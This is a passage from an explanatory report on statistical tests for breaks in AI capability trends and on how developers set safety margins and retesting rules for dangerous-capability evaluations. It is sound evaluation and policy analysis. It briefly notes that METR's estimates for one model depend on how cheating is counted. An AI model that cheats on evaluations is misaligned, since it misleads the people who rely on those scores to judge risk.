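p = (1 + 2F/(n − 4))^(−(n − 4)/2) = 2.5⁻⁴ ≈ 0.026

This is below the usual 5% limit, which corresponds to an F of about 4.5, so the forecaster would conclude that the trend had broken. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, equally variable and normally distributed. A high F also shows only that two lines fit better than one, which could happen if the trend had curved gently the whole time.

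### Searching for the date

The 2.6% applies only if the forecaster chose the date before looking at the data, for instance because a developer had announced the new method. If she tries every possible date and reports the largest F, she is more likely to find a break that isn't there. With 12 models and at least three on each side, there are seven possible dates, so the probability that at least one gives an F of 6.0 or more by chance could be as high as 7 × 2.6% ≈ 18%. The true figure is lower, because neighbouring dates divide the data in almost the same way, but she still needs a higher critical value.

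Statisticians call the largest F the sup-F. Donald Andrews worked out its distribution for long series in 1993, and tests based on it have since become standard. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that his critical values perform poorly when the size of the errors varies over time, or when the explanatory variables are highly persistent, meaning that each value depends heavily on the one before. They recommend a "wild bootstrap", in which a computer generates many artificial series without a break. Each point in these series gets its own residual from the real data, changed at random (for example, by flipping its sign), so points that were noisy in the real data stay noisy. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose sup-F is at least as large as the real one.

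Capability trends probably have similar problems. Some models' scores are much noisier than others', and an unusually good model can raise the level of its successors, so deviations from the trend persist. If random changes accumulate, as in Cooley and Prescott's model of drifting coefficients, a series can rise quickly for a year and look like a broken trend. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish accumulated random changes from a broken trend as one of three major advances in the field.

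Econometricians can also look for several breaks by testing one break against none, then two against one, and so on. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the methods for linear models. Each extra break leaves fewer data points for fitting each trend line, so a forecaster with fewer than 20 AI models can seldom look for more than one break.

### Testing for invariance

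Test scores can be just as useful after a break in a trend. If general ability and hacking skill both start to rise twice as fast, an evaluator can still predict one from the other. The evaluator needs to know whether the relation between them is invariant, meaning it stays the same when the regime changes.

To test whether a relation is invariant, economists find a known change of regime, such as a new rule for setting interest rates, and check whether the relation broke at the same time. If it held, that is evidence of invariance, but if it broke, estimates from before the change are no longer safe to use. Tests of super exogeneity follow this reasoning. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined the concept in 1983, and Ericsson and Irons applied it to the demand for money.

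Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, describes constant coefficients within the sample as a necessary condition for super exogeneity. They are not sufficient, because a relation that held while nothing important changed may still break under a new regime. A test can also miss a real break. Rudebusch's simulations showed this for modest changes in policy, although the breaks that researchers report in AI trends are much larger.

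### A break in December 2025

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies a sup-F test to experimental research taste, meaning skill at designing machine-learning experiments and interpreting their results. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes experiments and reads reports on them, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt serves as the baseline.

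Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. They also compare the model's final score with the expert's, regardless of how much compute the model used.

Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the logarithm of the multiplier against release date for 17 models that were at the frontier when released. They tested every release date that left at least three models on each side as a possible break. The F statistic was largest, at 26.5, for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in a thousand artificial series without a break gave an F that large. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0). Over nine months,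 it would grow about 1.6-fold at the older rate and eightfold at the newer one.

The final scores showed no significant break, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, in which final scores double every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8). The largest F for these scores was 7.2, also on 11 December, with a p-value of 0.12. If the researchers had fixed that date in advance and used the textbook formula, the p-value would have been about 0.008. Their p-value is higher partly because they searched across dates for the largest F, and partly because they used the actual residuals instead of assuming normally distributed errors.

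| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose by only 63%. A likely reason is that scores improve slowly late in a run. If the expert gained little in the last 20 hours, a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score in half the time. Whether progress has accelerated therefore depends on what one wants to predict. The multiplier is more useful for predicting how fast research will go, and the final score for predicting how good the results will be on a fixed budget.

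### How secure is the break?

The change in slope is better established than its date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on 11 December in only 48% of the draws and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The typical doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months under every variation in method they tried. A break remained in at least 91% of the draws under every variation except leaving out the two newest models, where it remained in 82%.

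The older trend is less certain than the newer one because only six of the fitted models came out before GPT-5.2, spread over two and a half years. The p-value comes from a bootstrap that treats the models' residuals as interchangeable, although some models' scores are noisier than others'. The 95% interval for GPT-4's multiplier runs from 0.01 to 0.08, an eightfold range, while the interval for Opus 5.5 covers less than a fourfold range. A wild bootstrap would account for the unequal noise, though an F of 26.5 would probably still be significant.

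Finding the date of a break also doesn't identify its cause. The inference budget may be one contributor. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly every reasoning model at its highest reasoning setting, and newer models often have higher settings. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier more than doubled between its low setting (0.58) and its maximum (1.29). The rise from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 was about three doublings, so greater reasoning effort could account for a good part of it.

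Other results fit this explanation. At about the same time, models began to make good use of larger token budgets on AISI's hacking tasks. In TasteVal, only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their score after 30 hours of computing time, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short, the doubling time after the break was longer. Part of the break may therefore come from models getting better at using a long session.

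### Withholding the scoring function

The TasteVal tasks give the model clearer feedback on each experiment than real research usually does. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the validation data, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5.

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The 95% intervals for the remaining share of the multiplier were 19% to 104% and 13% to 110%. The experts also did not attempt the harder version, so the comparison sets a model that could not see its scores against experts who could see theirs.

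The two models' multipliers fell by similar proportions when the scores were hidden. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 8 times that of Opus 4.5 with visible scores and about 9.5 times without them. If other models responded similarly, hiding the scores would lower the trend line without changing its slope. Two models are too few to establish this, and Jaffe and Sherburn claim only that they found no evidence of a different doubling time.

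### A general index and a specific skill

Jaffe and Sherburn again found a break at GPT-5.2 when they plotted the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, instead of the calendar (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points (3.1 to 8.8) after it. This suggests that faster general improvement in models does not fully explain the speedup in research taste. If it did, plotting against the ECI should have removed the break.

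This break affects predictions of a successor's skills from its general score. If the next model gains 10 ECI points, the older relation predicts that the multiplier will rise by a factor of 2^(10/15.7) ≈ 1.6, and the newer one by 2^(10/4.6) ≈ 4.5. An evaluator who knew the successor's ECI exactly but used the older relation could therefore have been wrong by a factor of almost three. The researchers found the date of the break in the data instead of starting from a known change in training, so their analysis isn't quite the economists' test of invariance.

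Forecasts can depend heavily on such a relation. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might speed up its own development, used about 8 ECI points per doubling under one set of assumptions. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this value with 4.6, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each round of progress faster than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations, which is fair because their tasks are much smaller and easier to check than research at a leading developer. The data also do not rule out the older value of 8, which is inside the interval for the newer rate.

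### The acceleration of 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind the ECI. It treats each benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Fitting this relation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks put every model on a single scale, so a trend can continue after models have mastered any one benchmark.

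They then fitted a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models. The bend came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration.

That threshold is much weaker than a significance test. In artificial data with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average. Suppose a forecaster initially gives an acceleration a 50% probability and the method never misses a real one. A detection would then raise her probability to only 1/(1 + 0.38) ≈ 72%. A ratio of 1.95 doesn't count as a detection. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

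OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, which provides a known change of regime for comparison. The researchers extended the trend as it stood at the start of that month, a date they chose because it was the hardest for the forecast. The forecast underestimated the following year's models, so the change to reasoning models did affect the trend, but the error was small. The estimated bend came about five months before the first reasoning model, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else contributed.

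METR's time horizons also lengthened faster from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a possible change in their doubling time from 7 months to 4. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The 196-day figure includes the recent models, so the difference between the older and newer trends is larger than these two figures suggest.

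These two series allow a rough test of invariance. The Rosetta Stone researchers related capability to METR's time horizon with this formula:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The two slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year then imply doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months, which are close to METR's 7 and 4. The relation between general capability and time horizon seems to have roughly held through the change in 2024, unlike the later relation between the ECI and research taste. But the researchers fitted the formula to models from both periods, which makes some agreement likely. A fairer test would be to fit the formula to models released before September 2024 and check it on later ones.

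### The hacking trend

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate gives a 2.8-fold increase and the second a 5.9-fold increase. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

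With only two newer models, a Chow test can't establish whether the trend has changed. A line passes exactly through any two points, so RSS_2 would be zero and the newer models would provide no information about the noise. A statistician can still test whether the two models are further from the old line than expected by chance, but even a clear result would not give a reliable slope for the new trend.

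AISI also checked whether its pre-Mythos estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range understates the uncertainty because the check doesn't cover errors that affect every model, such as an unrepresentative set of tasks. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and most task times are expert estimates, not measurements. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, even with a token limit, so the suite gives little indication of how much further its abilities extend.

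The dates in such trends can also be ambiguous. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved after further training, was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A chart that uses the original release date would place this improvement too early.

### When the measuring scale changes

Changing the measurements can create or hide a break. METR's original study used 170 tasks, while *Time Horizon 1.1* uses 228. If evaluators tested only new models on the new set, a difference in difficulty could look like a sudden change in progress. They can avoid this by rerunning the older models on it, if they are still available.

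In March 2026, METR also corrected its calculations, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). At one doubling every 89 days, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. If the correction lowered only the final point by 20%, 7.9 doublings would remain and the doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days, which is far too small a change to explain the acceleration since 2024. Over a nine-month trend, the same cut would have a larger effect, lengthening the doubling time to about 100 days.

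The choice of data and method can make a larger difference. AISI fitted its own trend to METR's results, using 80% time horizons and starting with the first reasoning model. It got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's own figure, which uses 50% time horizons and starts earlier, is 89 days, or about 2.9 months. Comparing METR's 2.9 months for software with AISI's 4.7 months for hacking therefore means comparing methods as well as skills.

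The unit of measurement can also represent different amounts of difficulty at different points on the scale. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

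To compare the two methods, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to some families of tasks and tested them on the rest. Their own estimates were more accurate on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance.

A flat stretch could look like a break, because even if ability rose steadily, the time horizon would climb quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down. METR's published figures mostly avoid this problem by accident. Because they are based on an assumed straight line, they track the models' underlying ability almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they track Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian state that they do not dispute the exponential trend.

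This result is more worrying for longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If it rose more steeply, progress measured in hours would seem to slow even if models kept improving as before.

They also found that a model's runs on the same task all gave the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeated runs therefore add less information than independent runs would. Error bars that treat every run as independent are too narrow, which makes a chance movement look more like a break.

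### Could the trend be levelling off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same time horizons could be part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. They fitted one to METR's results for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. Their curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, before the end of the data. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

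That comparison favours the sigmoid. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the time horizon itself, so the few strongest models account for nearly all of the total error. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

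Later models are well above this first curve. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point and has a time horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 results, so the curve's maximum should be roughly seven hours or less. METR has since estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. Both estimates are uncertain, but only a very large error would put the true values under the curve.

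Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which these results do not rule out. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each technology follows its own sigmoid, with estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A product of staggered sigmoids can provably keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this account, the exponential trend depends on a new technology taking over each time an old one levels off, and past growth can't show whether another will arrive in time.

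The second model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026. METR's chart ends in May 2026 with Mythos Preview, at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depend mainly on how cheating is counted. The data therefore stop just before the forecasts diverge. The compute multiplier in TasteVal was still rising with the newest models, which is some evidence against an early plateau, but TasteVal covers a much narrower skill than METR's software tasks.

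## Stability checks, safety margins and retesting rules

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can tell if a trend has changed. Evaluators therefore need ways to judge how far to trust a result outside the conditions that produced it. They can vary those conditions, try changes they expect others to make, set thresholds that leave room for further gains, and retest later.

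### Changing the test on purpose

To check whether a result is stable, an evaluator first fixes the tasks, prompts, scaffold, inference budget and scoring in a reference protocol. They then change one component, rerun the test and check whether the original conclusion still holds. A 3-point change matters if it takes the model across a danger threshold, even though a 10-point change may be harmless if the model stays far below it.

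*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to changes meant to make testing more efficient. The researchers tested three open models on two sets of about 2,000 questions each, which check whether a model relies on social stereotypes. In the reference protocol, the models answered every question, one at a time, with 16-bit weights. The researchers then had the models process many questions at once (batching), rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits (quantisation), or dropped some of the questions. They also tested the models on half the questions with either batching or 8-bit weights. The table gives the range of results across the three models and two question sets.

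| Change from the reference protocol | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Larger batches | −0.35 to +0.25 |
| 8-bit weights | −0.75 to +0.40 |
| 4-bit weights | −7.05 to +1.10 |
| Half the questions | −0.32 to +1.28 |
| Half the questions and larger batches | −1.13 to +0.70 |

Only the 4-bit weights reduced accuracy much, and the averages did not show which questions were affected. On the text questions, Google's Gemma 4 lost 14.4 points where the question contained enough information to answer it, and almost nothing where it did not. Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite pattern, losing 9.1 points on the ambiguous questions only. Gemma's measured bias on these questions even improved slightly while its accuracy fell, so someone studying bias would have reached a different conclusion from someone studying accuracy.

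With only about an eighth of the text questions, Gemma scored an average of 2.3 points higher than on the full set, across five different selections. The five scores had a standard deviation of only 0.36 points, partly because the selections overlapped. An evaluator who compared only the small sets would have found their close agreement reassuring, even though all five were probably easier than the full set.

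The figures come from bias tests on small open models, so the study's design is more useful for dangerous-capability testing than its numbers are. El Kady and colleagues also used the same judge model throughout. A fuller check would have varied the judge too, given how much the choice of judge mattered in Messing's analysis.

Quantisation matters for capability tests too, because companies may serve a model in a cheaper form than the one its developer tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and investigate if the results are far from published scores. An evaluator who unknowingly tested a degraded copy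 could clear a model that is more capable when another provider serves it.

### Combining changes

Changing one component at a time can miss interactions. If A and B are two changes, and Δ is the resulting change in the score, then

interaction = Δ(A and B together) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks under the reference protocol. A scaffold with better memory alone raises this to 45%, and a larger token budget alone raises it to 44%. Adding the two gains gives an expected 49% with both changes, but the better memory might also help the model use the extra tokens, and the combined result might be 58%. The interaction would then be 58 − 49 = 9 points, as large as the two separate gains combined.

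In the bias study, the effect of combining the changes was roughly the sum of their separate effects. For Gemma on the text questions, halving the question set added 1.28 points and batching subtracted 0.20, so the expected combined change was +1.08. The actual change was +0.70. Some of the 0.38-point difference may come from the choice of questions, because the 1.28 is an average over five selections.

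Testing every combination soon requires many runs. With five components and two settings for each, an evaluator needs 6 runs to change one at a time, 16 to add every pair, and 2⁵ = 32 to cover all combinations. It makes sense to start with the pairs that are likely to interact. The scaffold and the inference budget are an obvious choice, because some benchmarks have low inter-scaffold reliability and newer models' scores rise steeply with the budget.

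### What an equivalence margin adds

Failing to find a statistically significant difference between two protocols does not show that a result is stable, though evaluators often conclude that it does. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks under one protocol and 46 of another 100 under a second. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 7 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from about −18 to +10 points, which includes both no change and a very large one. An evaluator who ran only ten tasks would almost always find no significant difference.

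METR's 8-point gain from improving its GPT-4 agent was not significant either, and METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the result is stable. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, equal to the largest change that would not affect the decision, and concludes that the result is stable only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. The usual version uses a 90% interval, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and one to rule out a fall larger than the margin.

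With a margin of 5 points and different tasks under each protocol, an evaluator needs about 1,700 tasks per protocol for an 80% chance of demonstrating stability, even if the true change is zero. If the evaluator runs the same tasks under both protocols and the outcome differs on only 10% of them, about 340 tasks are enough. But AISI's hacking suite has 78 exercises, so on the same assumptions an evaluator could use it to demonstrate stability only to within about 10 points. For many tests of dangerous capabilities, evaluators therefore won't know whether the result is stable to within a few points.

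El Kady and colleagues set no margin, because the acceptable change depends on the application and they had not planned their study as an equivalence test. This is reasonable for a general study, but a developer deciding about a release needs a margin and can use the danger threshold to help set it. If a model scores 57 and the threshold is 60, a rise of 3 points would change the decision, so the margin has to be smaller than 3 points. Only increases matter here, so the evaluator can use a one-sided test, which needs somewhat less data.

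### A protocol for elicitation

The reference protocol should already be a serious attempt to get the model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, summarises a checklist for such attempts. Researchers first establish a baseline and choose the type of analysis. They run a pilot study and keep the data for improving the agent separate from the data for the final test. They also record failed attempts so that colleagues do not repeat them. The checklist also includes fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help.

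The institute adjusts this effort to the kind of attacker it is worried about. A lone amateur may know a few prompting tricks, while a well-funded group can afford to run several copies of a model working together. A result is therefore an estimate for a particular kind of attacker, and it may stop being valid when cheap tools give amateurs abilities that only experts had before.

Separating the tasks used for tuning from those used for the final test prevents evaluators from tuning an agent to the quirks of particular tasks and mistaking this for general ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 tasks, about 25 would be left for the final test, so a score of 50% would have a 95% interval of roughly ±20 points, which is far too wide to establish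 stability. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

Some failures are weak evidence about a model's ability. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) distinguish these spurious failures from real ones. An evaluator may correct a spurious failure during the final test by repairing the cause and rerunning the task, or even by counting the run as a success. For real failures, the evaluator makes a good-faith effort to reduce them on the development tasks, then leaves any that remain in the final test. Correcting spurious failures helps with stability because a failure that someone can quickly repair is poor evidence of what the model will be unable to do soon afterward. It also gives evaluators discretion over the score, so they need to record which failures they treated as spurious.

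### Testing a foreseeable change

Sometimes a developer knows what other people will do with a model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and train it for a harmful task. The developer cannot recall the weights afterward.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model with reinforcement learning and gave it suitable tools, to make it as good as they could at dangerous biology and hacking. They then compared it with other open models and with OpenAI's o3. The fine-tuned model generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It did somewhat better than existing open models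 in biology, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The study replaces a guess about later fine-tuning with a measurement, which is an improvement on testing the model only as released. But its conclusion depends on how well OpenAI's researchers could fine-tune the model with the methods they had in 2025. An attacker who starts from the same weights two years later will have better training methods and scaffolds. Any error in the earlier judgement about o3 also affects the study's comparison with o3.

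Evaluators can do something similar for a closed model by giving it the tools or token budget that its developer plans to offer in six months. They cannot test changes that nobody has thought of yet, so they need a safety margin for those.

### Calculating a safety margin

A safety margin allows for capability gains between one test and the next. METR (2024) recommended one in its example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. The gains might come from the developer's own work on the model or from work by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

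Suppose a model scores 40 on a test and the danger threshold is 60, which leaves a margin of 20 points. Evaluators expect improvements to add 12 points by the next test, and their upper estimate is 25.

expected later score = 40 + 12 = 52

upper estimate = 40 + 25 = 65

The expected gain fits within the margin, so a developer who considers only that gain would clear the model. But the upper estimate exceeds the margin, and staying safe under it would require a score of no more than 60 − 25 = 35.

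If the gain has only a 5% chance of exceeding 25 points, and its uncertainty follows a normal curve centred on 12, the standard deviation is (25 − 12)/1.645 ≈ 7.9 points. The chance that the gain exceeds the 20 points needed to cross the threshold is then about 16%. If the score of 40 also has a standard error of 5 points, the combined standard deviation is √(7.9² + 5²) ≈ 9.4, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises to about 20%. That risk might be tolerable if the threshold concerns writing convincing spam, but hardly if it concerns helping to build a biological weapon.

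Developers can also use this calculation to decide when to retest. Suppose both estimates cover six months and gains build up evenly. At the upper rate, the model would use up its 20-point margin in 6 × 20/25 = 4.8 months, so a retest at six months would come too late. A model that scored 50 would have a margin of only 10 points and need a retest within 2.4 months. On this reasoning, a model close to a threshold needs more frequent tests than one far below it.

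### Where estimates of later gains come from

The weak point is the estimate of the later gain. One method is to express past improvements as compute-equivalent gains and convert them into points. If a benchmark score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, then

gain in points = b × log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain)

The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that the benefit of elicitation is equivalent to multiplying training compute by between five and twenty. With b = 20, a fivefold increase is worth about 14 points and a twentyfold increase about 26. The margin in the example above would cover a 14-point gain but not a 26-point one, so the estimated range is too wide to settle the decision.

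Two researchers who sign as Eli and Joel estimated how quickly improvements accumulate around a given base model, starting from the review by Davidson and colleagues. They did this as part of risk assessment work at the non-profit SaferAI. They call their estimates "very rough" and conclude that the existing data are insufficient for good forecasts.

They also note that nobody knows how well separate improvements combine. In the example, two independent fivefold gains make a 25-fold gain, worth 28 points, but if both repair the same weakness, the total may be little more than 14 points. They want measurements on tests of dangerous capabilities too, because an average over many kinds of task may hide a large gain on dangerous ones.

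Anthropic also had difficulty predicting a safety margin. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for warning signs to appear a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) before a dangerous capability did. In a later review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on past observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale.

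Even a rough safety margin is better than none. A rough upper estimate of later gains would have prevented someone from clearing GPT-4 Turbo before Naptime because it scored just below a threshold. But a precise margin would imply more accuracy than these data support. When the consequences are severe, evaluators have good reason to use the upper estimate and to keep checking whether past gains stayed below it.

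### How retesting rules have changed

Developers' early policies set numerical triggers for new tests. Anthropic's first policy required them after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Because a fourfold step is smaller than the sixfold buffer, at least one test should have fallen within the buffer. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

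Most of these numbers are no longer used. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its time limit for testing from three months to six. It said it had finished one round of tests three days late because its teams needed time to improve elicitation, and that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced the old scheme with regular Risk Reports.

The move to reasoning models gave a good reason not to rely on raw compute to trigger retesting. It brought a large improvement for little extra training compute, so a rule requiring retests after a fourfold increase in compute would not have applied. Effective compute would have captured the change in principle, but only after someone had measured the models' performance.

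### What now triggers a new evaluation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more specific about dates than the other developers' current rules. There are now also two sets of public rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 version with OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and these public rules.

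| Rules | What prompts a new assessment or report | What the developer judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 3 to 6 months; on releasing a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Whether a difference in capability or risk is significant |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model for release; a change in use, such as publishing weights, that makes earlier reports inapplicable; an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Whether earlier reports still apply and whether a gain is large |
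| Google DeepMind | First outside release of a frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | What is meaningful or material, and how often to run early-warning tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points that each company defines, for example by time or compute; a material change that undermines the case for acceptable risk; generally every six months for a company's most capable models | Where to put the trigger points and whether the earlier case still holds |
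| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | What counts as a substantial modification, though the framework must explain how it decides |

Most of these rules are partly circular. A developer must reassess a model if its capabilities have changed significantly, but it often needs an assessment to find that out. Rules that trigger reassessment at a fixed date or a multiple of compute don't have this problem.

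Of the three kinds of prediction, the rules deal best with those about a later version of a model, because a release is an obvious event. They are weaker for the same model in a new setting. If an outside team builds a much better scaffold around a released Claude model, none of Anthropic's off-cycle triggers clearly applies, and the next Risk Report might be months away. The EU Code is stronger here because its examples of a material change include further post-training, new tools and more inference compute, and it asks companies for safety margins that allow for later improvements and weak elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

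Anthropic's policy addresses the trend across models in one place. It treats AI research as dangerously automated if, among other possibilities, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. The earlier rate must cover at least three generations of models, and automation must be a plausible cause. In effect, this makes a structural break in the trend a danger threshold. A break is hard to confirm from a few new models, so the policy sensibly lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling.

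Judgement can also lead to a stricter result. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in hacking, the highest in its framework. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had. The designation changed because of evidence gathered within a few weeks, well before any six-month deadline. The rules are also unsettled, as OpenAI was already revising the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

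### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The reviewers expect companies to keep monitoring a model and comparing the results with preset thresholds. They include this under risk treatment, a category that also covers security and safeguards. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and a company that matched the best framework on every criterion in that category would have scored 54%.

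The reviewers also want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They note that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model is unchanged. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so nobody can calculate a safety margin, meaning the distance to the threshold.

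These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice. Low scores are partly to be expected because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. SB 53 may add to this tendency. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every three months. Firms that expect to be fined for missing a deadline therefore have a reason to stop setting deadlines, which is the kind of response Lucas described.

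### The case for fixed triggers

Outsiders can check whether a developer met a fixed trigger. Anthropic's policy contained a number, so they could see that its tests were three days late. A fixed trigger also makes it harder to postpone a test when a competitor is about to release something, and it still applies when a developer wrongly believes that nothing important has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

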